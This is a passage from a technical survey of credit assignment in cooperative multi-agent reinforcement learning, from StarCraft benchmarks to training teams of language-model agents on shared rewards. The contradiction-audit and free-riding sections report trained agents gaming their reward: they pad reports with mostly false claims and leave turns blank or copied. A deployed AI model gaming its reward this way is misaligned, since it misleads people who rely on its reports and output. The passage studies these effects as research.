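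VDN's mistake comes from averaging. While the partner acts at random, A yields (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33 on average, whereas B and C yield −4. An additive estimate cannot represent that A is excellent when the partner takes one particular action, so it ranks A last.

QMIX needs a single ranking of each member's actions too. In the table, A is better than B if the partner chooses A and worse otherwise, which no monotonic function can represent exactly. QMIX ranked A last and valued each of the five joint actions that include A at −8.08, close to their average of −8. The restriction also allows a function that ranks A first, with a value of 8 when both members choose A and −6 for every other joint action. Its squared error over the nine joint actions would be lower (288 against 320). Training probably missed this solution because A looks worse on average early on.

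Son and colleagues' own method, QTRAN, learns the joint value separately, with no restriction on its form. It then fits individual values whose sum equals the joint value for the best joint action and is at least as high as the joint value for every other. In the example, the members' values for A were 3.84 and 4.16, which add up to 8. For A and B, the sum was 6.13, far above the true −12, but this error doesn't change which joint action is chosen because 6.13 is still below 8.

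Another test used groups of two and four hunters that received a reward of 1 for catching prey together and were penalized if one hunter caught it alone. With four hunters and the larger penalties, hunters trained with VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey. In the hardest case, one version of QTRAN still made progress, but a simpler version did not reach a positive score.

### COMA: a difference reward from a critic

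*Policy-gradient* methods adjust a policy directly, by making actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. The actor-critic algorithm is one of them. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, adapted it to groups in a method they call COMA. Each member has an actor that reads only its own history, and one central critic, which sees the state and the joint action, trains them all. COMA scores member *i*'s action by

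Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | hᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ))

The sum covers every action a′ᵢ that member *i* could have taken, weighted by the probability that its policy chooses it, with the others' actions, a₋ᵢ, held fixed. The score is therefore a difference reward that uses the member's average behaviour as the default and the critic's estimate of long-run reward in place of G.

With an accurate critic, the scores for an upstream turbine that steers half the time are again +0.5 for steering and −0.5 for full power. Once the turbine steers 90% of the time, the average rises from 14.5 to 14.9 and the scores become +0.1 and −0.9.

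For earlier learners, a drawback of this default was that the average changes as the member learns. Foerster and colleagues prove that in a policy-gradient method, subtracting this average leaves the expected direction of learning unchanged. The subtracted amount is the same whichever action the member takes, and the probabilities of the actions always add up to 1, so its effects on them cancel on average and the subtraction only reduces noise.

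COMA doesn't need a hand-picked default action or a simulator that can replay a moment with one action changed, but any error in its critic becomes an error in credit. Foerster and colleagues keep the critic small by giving it the other members' actions as input and having it output one value for each action the member could take, which for a turbine means only five outputs. They prove only that COMA converges to a local optimum, so it can still stop at a joint policy that no member can improve alone.

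### The StarCraft comparisons

Most of the early evidence comes from StarCraft, a video game in which two armies fight. Each unit on one side is a member with a limited view, and a built-in program controls the enemy. Foerster and colleagues ran 35 trials of each method. The table gives the average percentage of battles won, using the better version of a method where they tried two.

| Army on each side | Hand-written rule | Independent critics | Central critic, no counterfactual | COMA |
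|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 39 | 47 |

Using a central critic added 8 to 27 percentage points, and the counterfactual comparison added another 4 to 10. But with the mixed army, a simple rule (advance, then attack one enemy at a time) beat every learned method.

Rashid and colleagues compared QMIX, VDN and independent Q-learning on six StarCraft II maps, with 20 runs each. Independent learners never won consistently. VDN did about as well as QMIX with eight marines, but on two maps with mixed armies it did worse than a simple rule, and QMIX did clearly better. Such battles became a standard benchmark, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC).

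Researchers soon questioned whether these specialised methods were needed. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common actor-critic method that limits, or *clips*, how far a policy changes in one update. With a limit of 0.2, raising an action's probability from 0.30 to more than 0.36 in one update brings no further gain in the training objective. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained each member with PPO, using the shared reward and a critic that received only that member's observations. The members shared one set of network weights but used no other central information.

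Independent PPO (IPPO) beat QMIX on three difficult maps. Clipping the policy updates was essential, and lowering the learning rate did not have the same effect. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suspect that clipping prevents sudden changes in behaviour that would undo what the other members have learned.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison on 23 maps. They added MAPPO, which is PPO with a central critic, and tuned QMIX equally thoroughly. The table gives median win rates over six runs on some of the maps.

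| Map | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines against 3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.9 |
| 10 marines against 11 | 96.9 | 93.0 | 95.3 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 93.8 | 69.5 | 39.1 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 88.3 | 84.4 | 9.4 |
| Corridor | 100.0 | 98.4 | 84.4 |

MAPPO's median was at least as high as QMIX's on all 23 maps, and IPPO's median was at least as high as QMIX's on 21. Many of the gaps were only a few points, and individual runs of the same method differed widely on the hardest maps.

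The two papers give very different win rates for MAPPO on the corridor map. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite 0% from an early manuscript, while Yu and colleagues report 100%. Because the same method can produce both results, details such as the exact inputs to the critic probably matter more than whether the critic is centralized.

Central information did help in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. With two players, IPPO averaged 24.00 points out of 25 and MAPPO 23.89. With five players, IPPO averaged 20.75, VDN 21.28 and MAPPO 23.04. A critic that sees all the cards seems to help more when more players hold information that the others need.

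### What later benchmarks changed

*SMACv2* (2022) found a flaw in SMAC. On many of SMAC's maps, a policy given only the elapsed time won a fair share of battles. Members could therefore succeed by memorising a sequence of moves, which may be one reason why critics with only local information did so well. The new version generates fresh scenarios, so members have to react to what they see, and leading methods did considerably worse on it.

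*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) tested algorithms on a wide range of fully cooperative tasks, not only battles. Many that had led on SMAC and on a football simulator did worse there than standard methods, and on some tasks every algorithm failed. A method's rank on StarCraft is therefore weak evidence of how well it would control warehouse robots. Although the rankings did not carry over, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still presents VDN, QMIX, COMA and MAPPO as the main examples of CTDE. Researchers have done much less on groups of language models. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, counts 56 core methods for assigning credit when training language models, only four of them for several agents.

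IPPO's success also doesn't remove the problem in Son and colleagues' payoff table. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that IPPO had the same problem in a hunting game that penalised hunters for acting alone. They suggest that StarCraft avoids this problem because a battle lasts many steps, so members can coordinate gradually. For example, one unit can attack and a second can join it a moment later.

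### Choosing a method

The following starting points combine these results with practical judgement.

| Feature of the group | Case | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Number of members | Two or three | One central controller, if the links are reliable |
| | Up to a few dozen | Separate policies, trained with PPO on the shared reward |
| | Hundreds or more | Small teams with difference rewards |
| Similarity | Alike | One network for everyone |
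| | Alike, but with different roles | One network that also reads the member's identity |
| | Different sensors or actions | A separate network for each type |
| Communication in use | Fast and complete | One central controller, if the group is small |
| | Occasional messages | Separate policies that read the messages |
| | None | A central critic in training, especially if members hold different information |
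| Reward | At most steps | IPPO, then MAPPO |
| | Rare | Extra rewards for progress, with a regular check against G |
| | Penalty for cooperating alone | An agreed convention, or a method such as QTRAN |

Sharing one network means that every member's experience trains all of them. It also makes idle members less likely, because members with the same network and observations behave the same way. Yu and colleagues shared weights only among members with the same kinds of observations and actions. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that QMIX's mixing network can work like a manager, receiving members' action values and sending back corrections. This helps if the links are slow during training as well, because members don't have to transmit everything they observe.

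The advice on rare rewards has the weakest support. The StarCraft experiments rewarded members for damage to the enemy throughout the battle, although the aim was to win, and Yu and colleagues also used frequent rewards in football. These results don't show how the methods compare when the only reward comes at the end. Dividing credit better can't help until the group has earned a reward. Foerster and colleagues found that the main obstacle to larger groups was the difficulty of exploring together, not the size of the central critic. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also report mixed results for QTRAN and similar methods, so a convention is often the safer remedy when one is available.

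IPPO is a sensible baseline for most groups because it has few parts that can fail. The designer can then add a central critic, using the same number of trials and the same tuning effort, and keep it only if G is higher than with IPPO. After training, it is worth testing changes by two members at once. Ten turbines with five possible angles each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 alternative settings in which both turbines change, so testing one situation takes 720 simulations. If two turbines can raise G together when neither can do so alone, the group has stopped at a poor equilibrium, and longer training with the same method may not get it out.

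## Training groups of language-model agents on a collective reward

In StarCraft, team members that learned from the shared reward alone often did as well as those trained with purpose-built credit methods. Two papers from November 2026 give mixed evidence on whether this also holds for groups of language-model agents. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of up to nine agents on one undivided collective reward, and the teams improved on a wide range of tasks. He, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *Recursive Collective Intelligence* that a team of four trained on a shared reward learned to fill its report with false claims, while with Shapley credit it learned to make fewer and better claims.

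Individual credit is more useful for language-model agents, but it is also harder to compute. A team may write millions of tokens before anything scores the result, so training has to improve a great many choices using a single number. To measure one agent's contribution, the designer may have to rerun hours of work without that agent.

### One advantage for every token

Training programs for language models often don't use a critic. Instead, the program runs the same task several times and subtracts the average reward from each run's reward to get that run's *advantage*. Suppose four runs pass 2, 4, 6 and 8 software tests, and the reward is the number of tests passed. The average is 5, so the advantages are −3, −1, +1 and +3 before any rescaling. Training then makes every token in the better runs more likely and every token in the worse runs less likely.

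Zarov and colleagues, who work at General Reasoning, the company that developed Avalon-M1, apply this to a whole team and call it reinforcement learning from collective rewards. A training run goes as follows:

1. A lead agent, the "CEO", reads the task, writes a plan and hires up to eight specialists. It gives each one a role and a set of tools, and can hire or fire later.
2. The agents work at the same time in a shared folder. They post to channels, send direct messages and can read one another's full working record.
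3. The run ends when the task ends, the CEO submits a final answer or the time limit expires.
4. The program adds up all the rewards that any agent earned and compares the total with those of other runs of the same task, usually 16 runs in all. Every token that any agent wrote then receives the same advantage.

All the agents have the same weights, so a specialist differs from the CEO only in its instructions and in what it has read. If an idle specialist belongs to a team with an advantage of +3, training makes its idle remarks more likely too. The method relies on such remarks appearing about as often in bad runs as in good ones, so that their effects cancel over many runs.

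A shared reward by itself doesn't encourage agents to work in parallel. If one agent passes all the tests in six hours and eight agents pass them in two, both runs get the same reward. Zarov and colleagues therefore stop each run at a time limit, which rises from two hours at the start of training to just over five at the end. In their evaluations, the clock advances by one second for every 50 tokens an agent writes. At that rate, a job that needs 540,000 tokens takes one agent three hours, so a two-hour limit would stop it with a third of the work undone. Two agents that split the job evenly would finish in an hour and a half. Because the clock is calculated from tokens, a busy server doesn't reduce the agents' time.

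The time limit is useful only if unfinished work can earn some reward. Zarov and colleagues therefore favour tasks that give partial credit, such as the share of tests a program passes, changes in the value of an investment portfolio or points in a computer game. Their 147 training environments contained more than two million tasks, and training reached 30,509 of them. The training program chose environments more often when their rewards were changing, and returned more often to tasks on which some runs did much better than others.

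The training reward included the task result and deductions for faulty tool calls and for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allowed. Without the hiring deduction, a model that was better at working alone might have learned not to hire anyone. Because of that deduction, the experiment can't show whether a collective reward alone would lead an agent to form a team.

### What the learning curve shows

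The company began with a 120-billion-parameter model from Nvidia and first trained it to imitate 38,374 examples generated by another language model, GLM-5.2. It then ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, and 12 of the 16 scores improved.

| Benchmark | Before | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRACO-Internal (research reports) | 34.7% | 54.8% |
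| FrontierFinance (financial work) | 24.1% | 41.5% |
| EdgeBench (long research and engineering projects) | 8.1% | 18.9% |
| Average of all 16 | 46.3% | 51.8% |

These results show that a shared reward can carry enough information to train a large team, which many researchers had doubted. Zarov and colleagues report no run in which each agent received its own credit, so the results don't establish that a shared reward works as well as individual credit.

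Some of the rise could also come from the model becoming better at research and finance, rather than from better teamwork. Each score is an average over four team sizes, one of which is a single agent with no specialists, and a fifth of the training runs were also for a single agent. Training a single agent on the same environments with the same amount of computation would separate the two effects, but Zarov and colleagues say they didn't have the budget for that run. The company measured all the scores itself, and it ran DRACO on an internal collection of documents, so its DRACO score isn't comparable with published ones.

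### Hierarchy and division of labour

The teams also changed how they organised themselves. At first, every specialist reported directly to the CEO. In 15 environments where the team had to build software from scratch, "lead" roles made up about 1% of hires for the first 80 steps and 11% by the end of training. On EdgeBench, which was not used in training, the share rose from about 2% to 8.2%.

A lead engineer in these teams mainly did production work rather than management. It made twice as many calls to production tools as the other specialists and used 6.5% of its calls for coordination, compared with 31% for the rest. The others read the lead's working record 15 times as often as they read another colleague's. The CEO also focused on the lead's record and largely stopped inspecting the other specialists. One agent therefore wrote most of the central code while the others tested, reviewed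 and added to it.

| Behaviour | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Opening plans that split the software by component | 71% | 36% |
| Opening plans with one builder, plus testers and reviewers | 22% | 49% |
| Teams in which an agent reviews another's work | 40% | 67% |
| Teams in which a specialist plans or offers to help another | 10% | nearly 60% |

The division of labour varied with the task. Teams in business simulations hired more agents to manage risk, while teams that wrote research reports replaced some researchers with agents that checked facts. The increase in offers of help is to be expected under a shared reward, since colleagues' progress raises the reward for each agent's tokens, but an agent can offer help without giving any.

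Zarov and colleagues also measured the share of working time spent on coordination, which rose from 12% with one specialist to 30% with eight. That is less than it would be if every agent had to keep in touch with every other. Among runs of the same task, teams that coordinated very little or very heavily scored below average. The best share was 5–15% for small teams and 15–20% for large ones. A common reward can therefore teach a team to limit the time it spends coordinating, even though nobody tells an individual agent that it has sent too many messages.

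Adding agents brought diminishing returns in lines of code. Doubling the number of specialists increased the lines written by about a third overall, by about 60% in open-ended tasks and by about 24% in tasks with a fixed specification. These figures are only a rough guide, because lines of code are a poor measure of useful work and the calculation leaves out the CEO's contribution.

The company gave the teams a CEO from the start, and the model's earlier training data presumably included a lot of text about human companies. Hierarchy could therefore be an existing pattern that training on the collective reward made more frequent. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge both influences, and they haven't established how much any of these habits contributed to the scores.

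The cooperative habits also didn't extend to games with separate payoffs. In one game, eight agents each choose between hunting a stag, which succeeds only if at least six take part, and catching a hare, which brings a certain but smaller reward. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% over the course of training, as agents reasoned more about the risk that others wouldn't join. In a public goods game, contributions peaked at 81% of what the agents had, fell to 31% and then recovered to about half. When the agents could punish one another, contributions stayed above 90% throughout. Training on a common reward had taught the agents to work together inside a company, but it hadn't made them trust strangers. (The company's separate tests of whether agents report problems to people concern effects outside the reward.)

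### The contradiction audit

He et al. compared several reward schemes. They had a language model rewrite some passages in the documentation of well-known software projects so that they contradicted others, then asked a team of agents to find the contradictions. Each collection of passages contained 20 contradictions. Every agent could search and open all the passages. To report a contradiction, an agent had to quote the conflicting text from both places. The team's answer was the combined list of its members' reports, without duplicates.

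*Recall* is the share of the 20 contradictions that the team finds, and *precision* is the share of its claims that are right. *F1* combines the two and is high only when both are high. He and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, in teams of four for 40 steps, with F1 as the score. They tested it on 16 new collections, with two runs on each. All figures are percentages.

| Training reward | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 in teams of eight |
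|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 33.3 | 6.2 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Each agent's own F1 | 12.2 | 5.5 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| Imitation of successful runs | 30.9 | 7.8 | 12.3 | 16.3 |
| The team's F1, shared | 15.3 | 8.3 | 10.9 | 15.8 |
| Shapley credit | 58.4 | 9.2 | 15.9 | 20.1 |

With 20 contradictions per collection, the percentages amount to about 1.2 correct and 2.5 false claims for the untrained team, 1.7 correct and 9 false for the team with the shared reward, and 1.8 correct and 1.3 false for the team with Shapley credit. The two trained teams found nearly the same number of real contradictions and differed mainly in their false claims, which matters a great deal to anyone who has to check every claim by hand. On F1, the measure the teams were trained on, Shapley credit beat the shared reward by 5 points in teams of four and 4.3 in teams of eight. In teams of eight, Shapley credit was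 only slightly better than no training.

Agents rewarded for their own F1 more than doubled their score when working alone, but in a team of four they did worse than untrained agents.

Shapley credit takes little compute to calculate in this task. The team's answer is a merged list, so the program can calculate what any subset of the four agents would have scored by merging only their claims, which takes 16 short calculations and no new runs. Each agent's reward was one quarter the team's F1 and three quarters its own Shapley credit, scaled so that the average reward per agent still equalled the team's F1. An agent also passed half of any positive credit to the agents whose messages it had cited. In a related test where each agent could open only some of the passages, leaving out this credit sharing made little difference, so the benefit came mainly from the Shapley credit itself.

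### When a doubtful claim is worth reporting

Part of the explanation is a threshold that depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a team has made *r* claims, of which *h* are right, and the documents contain *t* contradictions. Its F1 is

F1 = 2h / (r + t)

An agent now considers adding a claim that has a probability *q* of being right. The expected score becomes 2(h + q) / (r + 1 + t), which is higher than before exactly when

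q > h / (r + t) = F1 / 2

If t = 20 and a team makes four claims, one of which is right, F1 is 2/24, or about 0.083. Adding another claim raises the expected score if that claim has more than a 4.2% chance of being right. A team that does badly can therefore raise its expected score by reporting claims that are almost certainly false.

When each agent's reward is its own F1, the threshold is lower still, because one agent usually finds less than the team does. Suppose an agent's own F1 is 0.04 and the team's is 0.10, which gives thresholds of 2% and 5%. A claim with a 3% chance of being right then raises the agent's expected F1 but lowers the team's. He and colleagues use this to explain why training agents on their own success damages the team.

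The threshold depends on the score. Adding a claim never lowers recall, so under recall any claim is worth making. When one training run rewarded each agent's own recall, the number of claims per run rose from 0.8 to 36 within about 30 steps, and precision fell from 34% to 5%. A score that adds 1 for each true claim and deducts *c* for each false one has a threshold of *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 0.5, an agent should report only claims with at least a one-in-three chance of being right. In training, this score raised precision from 28% to roughly 50%, but the agents also withheld correct findings.

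The threshold doesn't explain why Shapley credit did better than the shared reward. An agent that maximises the shared reward maximises the team's F1, so it already faces the team's threshold. Shapley credit also averages over smaller groups of members, which usually have a lower F1, so its threshold should be slightly lower, if anything. Maximising F1 may even account for part of the drop in precision under the shared reward, since recall rose and F1 didn't fall in teams of four.

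A more likely explanation is that Shapley credit makes it easier for an agent to learn which claims were wrong. He and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which three agents look for four contradictions. For simplicity, each true claim adds 0.25 to the score and each false one subtracts 0.0625.

| Agent | Its claims | Own success | Shared reward | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two true | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
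| 2 | One true (also found by agent 1), one false | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| 3 | Three false | −0.188 | 0.250 | −0.188 |

Agents 1 and 3 receive the same shared reward, so if the team's total is above average, training makes the three false claims more likely. Over enough runs, teams with many false claims would score below average and training would correct the error, but forty steps may not be enough.

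Precision didn't improve immediately with Shapley credit either. In the first ten steps of a training run with Shapley credit and F1, it fell from 25% to 20%. The 58.4% figure was measured at step 40, on collections that were new to the agents. It would be useful to know whether precision keeps rising after that, and whether training with a different random seed gives a similar result.

### Agents that leave the work to others

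Free-riding can also appear between two agents that take turns, even though each depends on what the other has written. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a pair of agents that solve mathematics problems with a method called ReMA. A planning agent breaks the problem into steps, a reasoning agent carries them out, and the two agents alternate until they have an answer. Both have the same weights, and every turn receives the same reward, based on the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often left its turn blank or just repeated what the planner had written.

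To measure a turn's influence, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model from using that turn's text and checked how much its predictions for the next turn changed. Before training, both agents had a substantial influence. After training, the planner had far more influence than the reasoning agent. Training did not improve accuracy, which went from 75.0% to 74.4% on a set of 500 problems, a difference of three problems. Telling the agents not to give trivial responses raised accuracy to 75.6%.

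Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to one term in the training formula, which divides each run's effect by its number of turns, T, to keep long conversations from dominating. Suppose two runs start the same way and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six. Each turn counts for 1/2 in the short run and 1/6 in the long run, so training reinforces the short run's turns three times as strongly. Conversations with blank or copied turns tended to be shorter early in training, so the formula reinforced them.

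This argument works for successful runs. Zhang and colleagues say that the formula also penalises short runs less when they fail, but it appears to penalise them more. Each turn would have a weight of 1/2 in the penalty for a failed two-turn run, but only 1/6 for a failed six-turn run. If short and long runs succeed equally often, the two effects should roughly cancel. The bias would then matter mainly on problems where the planner can do well without help, which may include many school-style mathematics problems.

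Their remedy has three parts. The first, removing the division by T, only reduced the problem. The second rewards a turn for its influence on the next one. A single conversation gives a noisy estimate of this influence, so the program groups turns that express similar ideas in different conversations and averages their influence. The third rewards the reasoning agent for discarding its earlier work and starting again when that helps, because agents that talk more have more chances to be misled by their own mistakes. With all three parts, accuracy rose to 78.4%, which is 17 more correct answers than the untrained pair gave.

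An agent can score well on influence without being useful. For example, a reasoning agent that makes a convincing mistake can completely change the planner's next turn. The reward for the final answer has to correct for this.

If dividing by T is the main cause of the free-riding, the designer can change the formula and keep the shared reward. Avalon-M1's time limit may have had the opposite effect and discouraged free-riding, because an idle specialist leaves work undone when time runs out, whereas a blank turn helps end a conversation sooner. The deduction for hiring too few specialists wouldn't have prevented idleness, since an agent can be hired and do nothing.

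### SHARP: removing one agent at a time

Most team tasks don't produce a list that a program can split by author. SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), estimates individual credit for a planner that sends workers to search the web and use other tools. The planner and the workers share one set of weights. Each agent's reward is a weighted sum of three parts:

- 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the same for everyone;
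- the agent's own marginal credit;
- the share of its tool calls that were valid.

To find a worker's marginal credit, the program masks only that worker's part of the record and checks whether the final answer is right. The credit is 1 if the answer becomes wrong without the worker, 0 if nothing changes, and −1 if the answer becomes right. The planner receives a portion of the workers' average credit, with negative values counted as zero.

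This is a difference reward because it removes each worker only from the full team, although the paper calls it an approximation of Shapley credit. Two workers that look up the same date each get 0, like the two rovers that photographed the same rock, whereas Shapley credit would give each worker half the credit. The planner also gets no marginal credit in that case, which at least avoids rewarding it for ordering the same work twice.

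SHARP was tested on four sets of questions that require searching for and combining information. The closest competing method, MATPO, also trains a planner and workers but gives them only a shared reward. Both methods used the same 8-billion-parameter model.

| Question set | Shared reward (MATPO) | SHARP |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 47.00 | 50.76 |
| GAIA-text | 31.65 | 33.70 |
| WebWalkerQA | 7.47 | 8.50 |
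| FRAMES | 37.10 | 37.29 |
| Average | 30.81 | 32.56 |

The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 14.05% over other multi-agent methods. The gain over the shared-reward method is 1.75 points, or just under 6%. SHARP also rewards valid tool calls, so individual credit may not account for the whole gain. The share of workers that harmed the result fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. If only about one worker in 20 does harm without individual credit, there are few harmful workers for it to correct.

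### Training only the orchestrator

In Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 system, an *orchestrator* splits a task and hands the parts to sub-agents. According to Zarov and colleagues, Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and froze the sub-agents, because it was unclear which agent deserved credit and because training them all together was unstable.

If the sub-agents are frozen, only the orchestrator learns, so it can receive the whole collective reward. If a sub-agent fails, the orchestrator can learn to give it clearer instructions, check its work or use another one. The sub-agents also behave consistently, so the orchestrator doesn't have to keep adapting to changes in them. It still has to learn which of its many decisions mattered. The sub-agents can't learn to cooperate better, for example by warning the orchestrator when their instructions conflict.

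*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reports Moonshot's figures of up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5, and 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6. Nobody outside the company has reproduced these figures. They describe the scale at which the system can run, but don't show that freezing the sub-agents gives better results than training them.

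Training one agent while freezing the others suits a team with one clear decision-maker. But in the contradiction audit, where all members do the same job, He and colleagues' "one trainee" baseline finished with an F1 of 8.4%, below the untrained team.

Developers have also tried compromises. Zarov and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's training supplemented the team's reward with a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for delay. In a selection of 84 works up to May 2026, Zhang labels ten as using a shared reward and 15 as using a mixture of reward types. The selection isn't representative, but it shows that designers often combine reward types.

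### What could reconcile the results

The conclusions of the two November papers can both be true. In one, Zarov and colleagues conclude that a team can learn useful ways of working without individual credit. In the other, He and colleagues conclude that individual credit worked better in one task. These conclusions conflict only if one of them is supposed to hold for all teams. The experiments also differ in almost every respect.

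| | Zarov and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 120 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
| Team | Up to nine agents with different roles | Four agents with the same role |
| Training steps | 200 | 40 |
| Team runs per step | About 3,200, later up to 14,400 | 64 |
| Tasks | 147 environments | One kind of audit |
| How the team combines its work | Agents build on and correct shared files | Every claim goes into the answer |

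The amount of data may be the most important difference, because averaging over more runs reduces the noise in a shared reward. If all runs were equally noisy, an estimate from 3,200 runs per step would have about a seventh of the noise of one from 64 runs, and an estimate from 14,400 runs would have about a fifteenth. Avalon-M1's runs are probably noisier, since they last for hours and cover many kinds of task. Still, the company could rely on irrelevant behaviour cancelling out over many runs, which a team with 64 runs per step can't do. Zarov and colleagues say their method needed large batches and may not extend to hundreds of agents.

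Model size also matters. A capable model already does many useful things before training, so the shared reward mostly has to make it do them more often. The 4-billion-parameter model found barely one contradiction in 16. Rewarding the wrong agent is a more serious mistake when there are so few correct claims to learn from.

The way a team combines its work also affects how much individual credit assignment is needed. In the audit, nobody can remove a colleague's false claim, so every error lowers the score. In a software team, a tester can find an error and the lead can fix it before the work is scored. A team that checks its own work can therefore tolerate its members' mistakes. Avalon-M1's teams did more checking as training went on. If the audit team had an editor who could delete claims, the shared reward might do much better.

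The scoring rule could explain some of the rest. F1 encourages a weak team to report doubtful claims, while a score based on passing tests gives no direct benefit for adding bad code. A designer who sees precision collapse should therefore check the scoring rule before changing how the team divides the reward.

None of these explanations has been tested separately, and most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the outcome. General Reasoning evaluated its own model. He and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and SHARP's developers each compared their own method with alternatives they had less reason to tune.

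For now, designers can reasonably choose between Shapley credit and a shared reward by how much computation the credit takes. If a program can identify which agent produced each part of the result, as with a list of claims, Shapley credit takes almost no computation and is worth trying. If measuring one agent's contribution means repeating a five-hour project, the designer could use the same computation for more runs with the shared reward.

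### An experiment that would decide

The least demanding useful test would extend the audit. Researchers could train the same 4-billion-parameter model with the shared reward and with Shapley credit, using 64 runs per step in one version and 3,200 in another, until both scores stopped improving. They would need several random seeds for each version, because the present comparison is based on 32 test runs per method.

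If the shared reward caught up with Shapley credit in the larger version, noise would explain most of the difference, and the choice would depend on the price of computation. If Shapley credit stayed ahead, the shared reward would be leading the team to a worse solution, and more data wouldn't help. Shapley credit could also lead to a worse solution. In the earlier turbine example, Shapley credit with actions held fixed gave the upstream turbine no incentive to steer, so a team trained on it might improve quickly and then stop below the best result.

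Repeating the comparison with an editor that can delete claims would test whether checking makes individual credit unnecessary. Replacing F1 with a score that deducts more for false claims would test the threshold. Both changes need to apply to the shared reward and to Shapley credit.

The same comparison would then have to work on long projects like Avalon-M1's, with one model, one set of tools and one set of tasks. It should include a shared reward, a difference reward for each agent, an orchestrator trained with frozen specialists, and a single agent trained alone. Each version should get the same total computation, including any used to estimate credit. Software projects are a good place to start, because a program can sometimes remove one agent's changes and rerun the tests in minutes, without repeating the whole project.

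## Testing whether the group gains from acting as one

Five copies of a language model that debate a question can do better than one copy answering alone, even if the debate itself doesn't help. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives an example based on experiments by Choi and colleagues with 14 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, one copy was right 67.0% of the time, and five copies were right 71.5% of the time after debating. But a majority vote over the five answers, taken before the copies had read one another's work, was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate undid part of the gain from having five answers.

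A fair test compares the group with a single member, with several members working separately, and with versions of both that can use as much computation as the group.

### What counts as equal computation

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources: tokens spent on thinking, all tokens read and written, money, time, independent attempts, and calls to tools. Two systems can rarely match on all six, so the researcher should decide which ones have to match before seeing any results. The amounts don't have to be equal. To claim a gain, the researcher must show that the group beat an alternative that had at least as much of each chosen resource. To reject a claimed gain, the researcher only needs an alternative that did as well with no more of any of them. The vote in the example uses only answers that the debaters had already written, so it uses fewer resources than the debate and still does better.

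Counting agents understates what a debate costs, because the agents also read. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and from the second round on each reads the latest message from every other agent. The debate then uses as many tokens as

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers, where *r* is the share of an answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. For five agents and three rounds, k = 15 + 40r. If *r* is 0.2, the debate costs as much as 23 independent answers, so a vote with the same budget has 23 voters instead of five.

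### The equal-budget ladder

He and colleagues turned these comparisons into a three-level scale, the *equal-budget ladder*. They first convert the group's tokens into a number of independent agents, *n*. If a group writes 10,000 tokens and an agent working alone writes 2,000, *n* is 5.

To see how the levels differ, suppose a test consists of yes-or-no questions, half easy and half misleading. Each agent is right 90% of the time on the easy ones and 10% on the misleading ones.

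| Level | The group has to be right more often than | In the example, with n = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One agent | 50% |
| 2 | The majority vote of *n* independent agents | 50% |
| 3 | At least one of *n* independent agents | 70% |

With voting, the group gets 99% of the easy questions right but only 1% of the misleading ones, so the average stays at 50%. But at least one of the five agents is right on 41% of the misleading questions and almost all of the easy ones. In general, if each of *n* agents has probability *p* of getting a particular question right, the standard for level 3 is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, averaged over the questions, which researchers call *pass@n*.

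No method of choosing among independent answers can beat pass@n, the share of questions that at least one of *n* agents answers correctly. If all *n* answers are wrong, the method has to choose a wrong one, whether it counts votes, compares the agents' confidence or uses another model as a judge. A group that beats pass@n must therefore have produced correct answers that its members wouldn't have given separately. For example, one agent may know when a contract ends and another how much notice it requires, so they can work out the deadline for cancelling it only by combining what they know.

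Level 3 is hard to reach when there are few possible answers. If six agents guess at random among three options, at least one is right 91% of the time, although nobody could tell which one. A group that falls short of level 3 may still benefit from talking. The ladder is lenient in one respect, because He and colleagues count the tokens a group's members write but not those they read.

### When every member sees the same material

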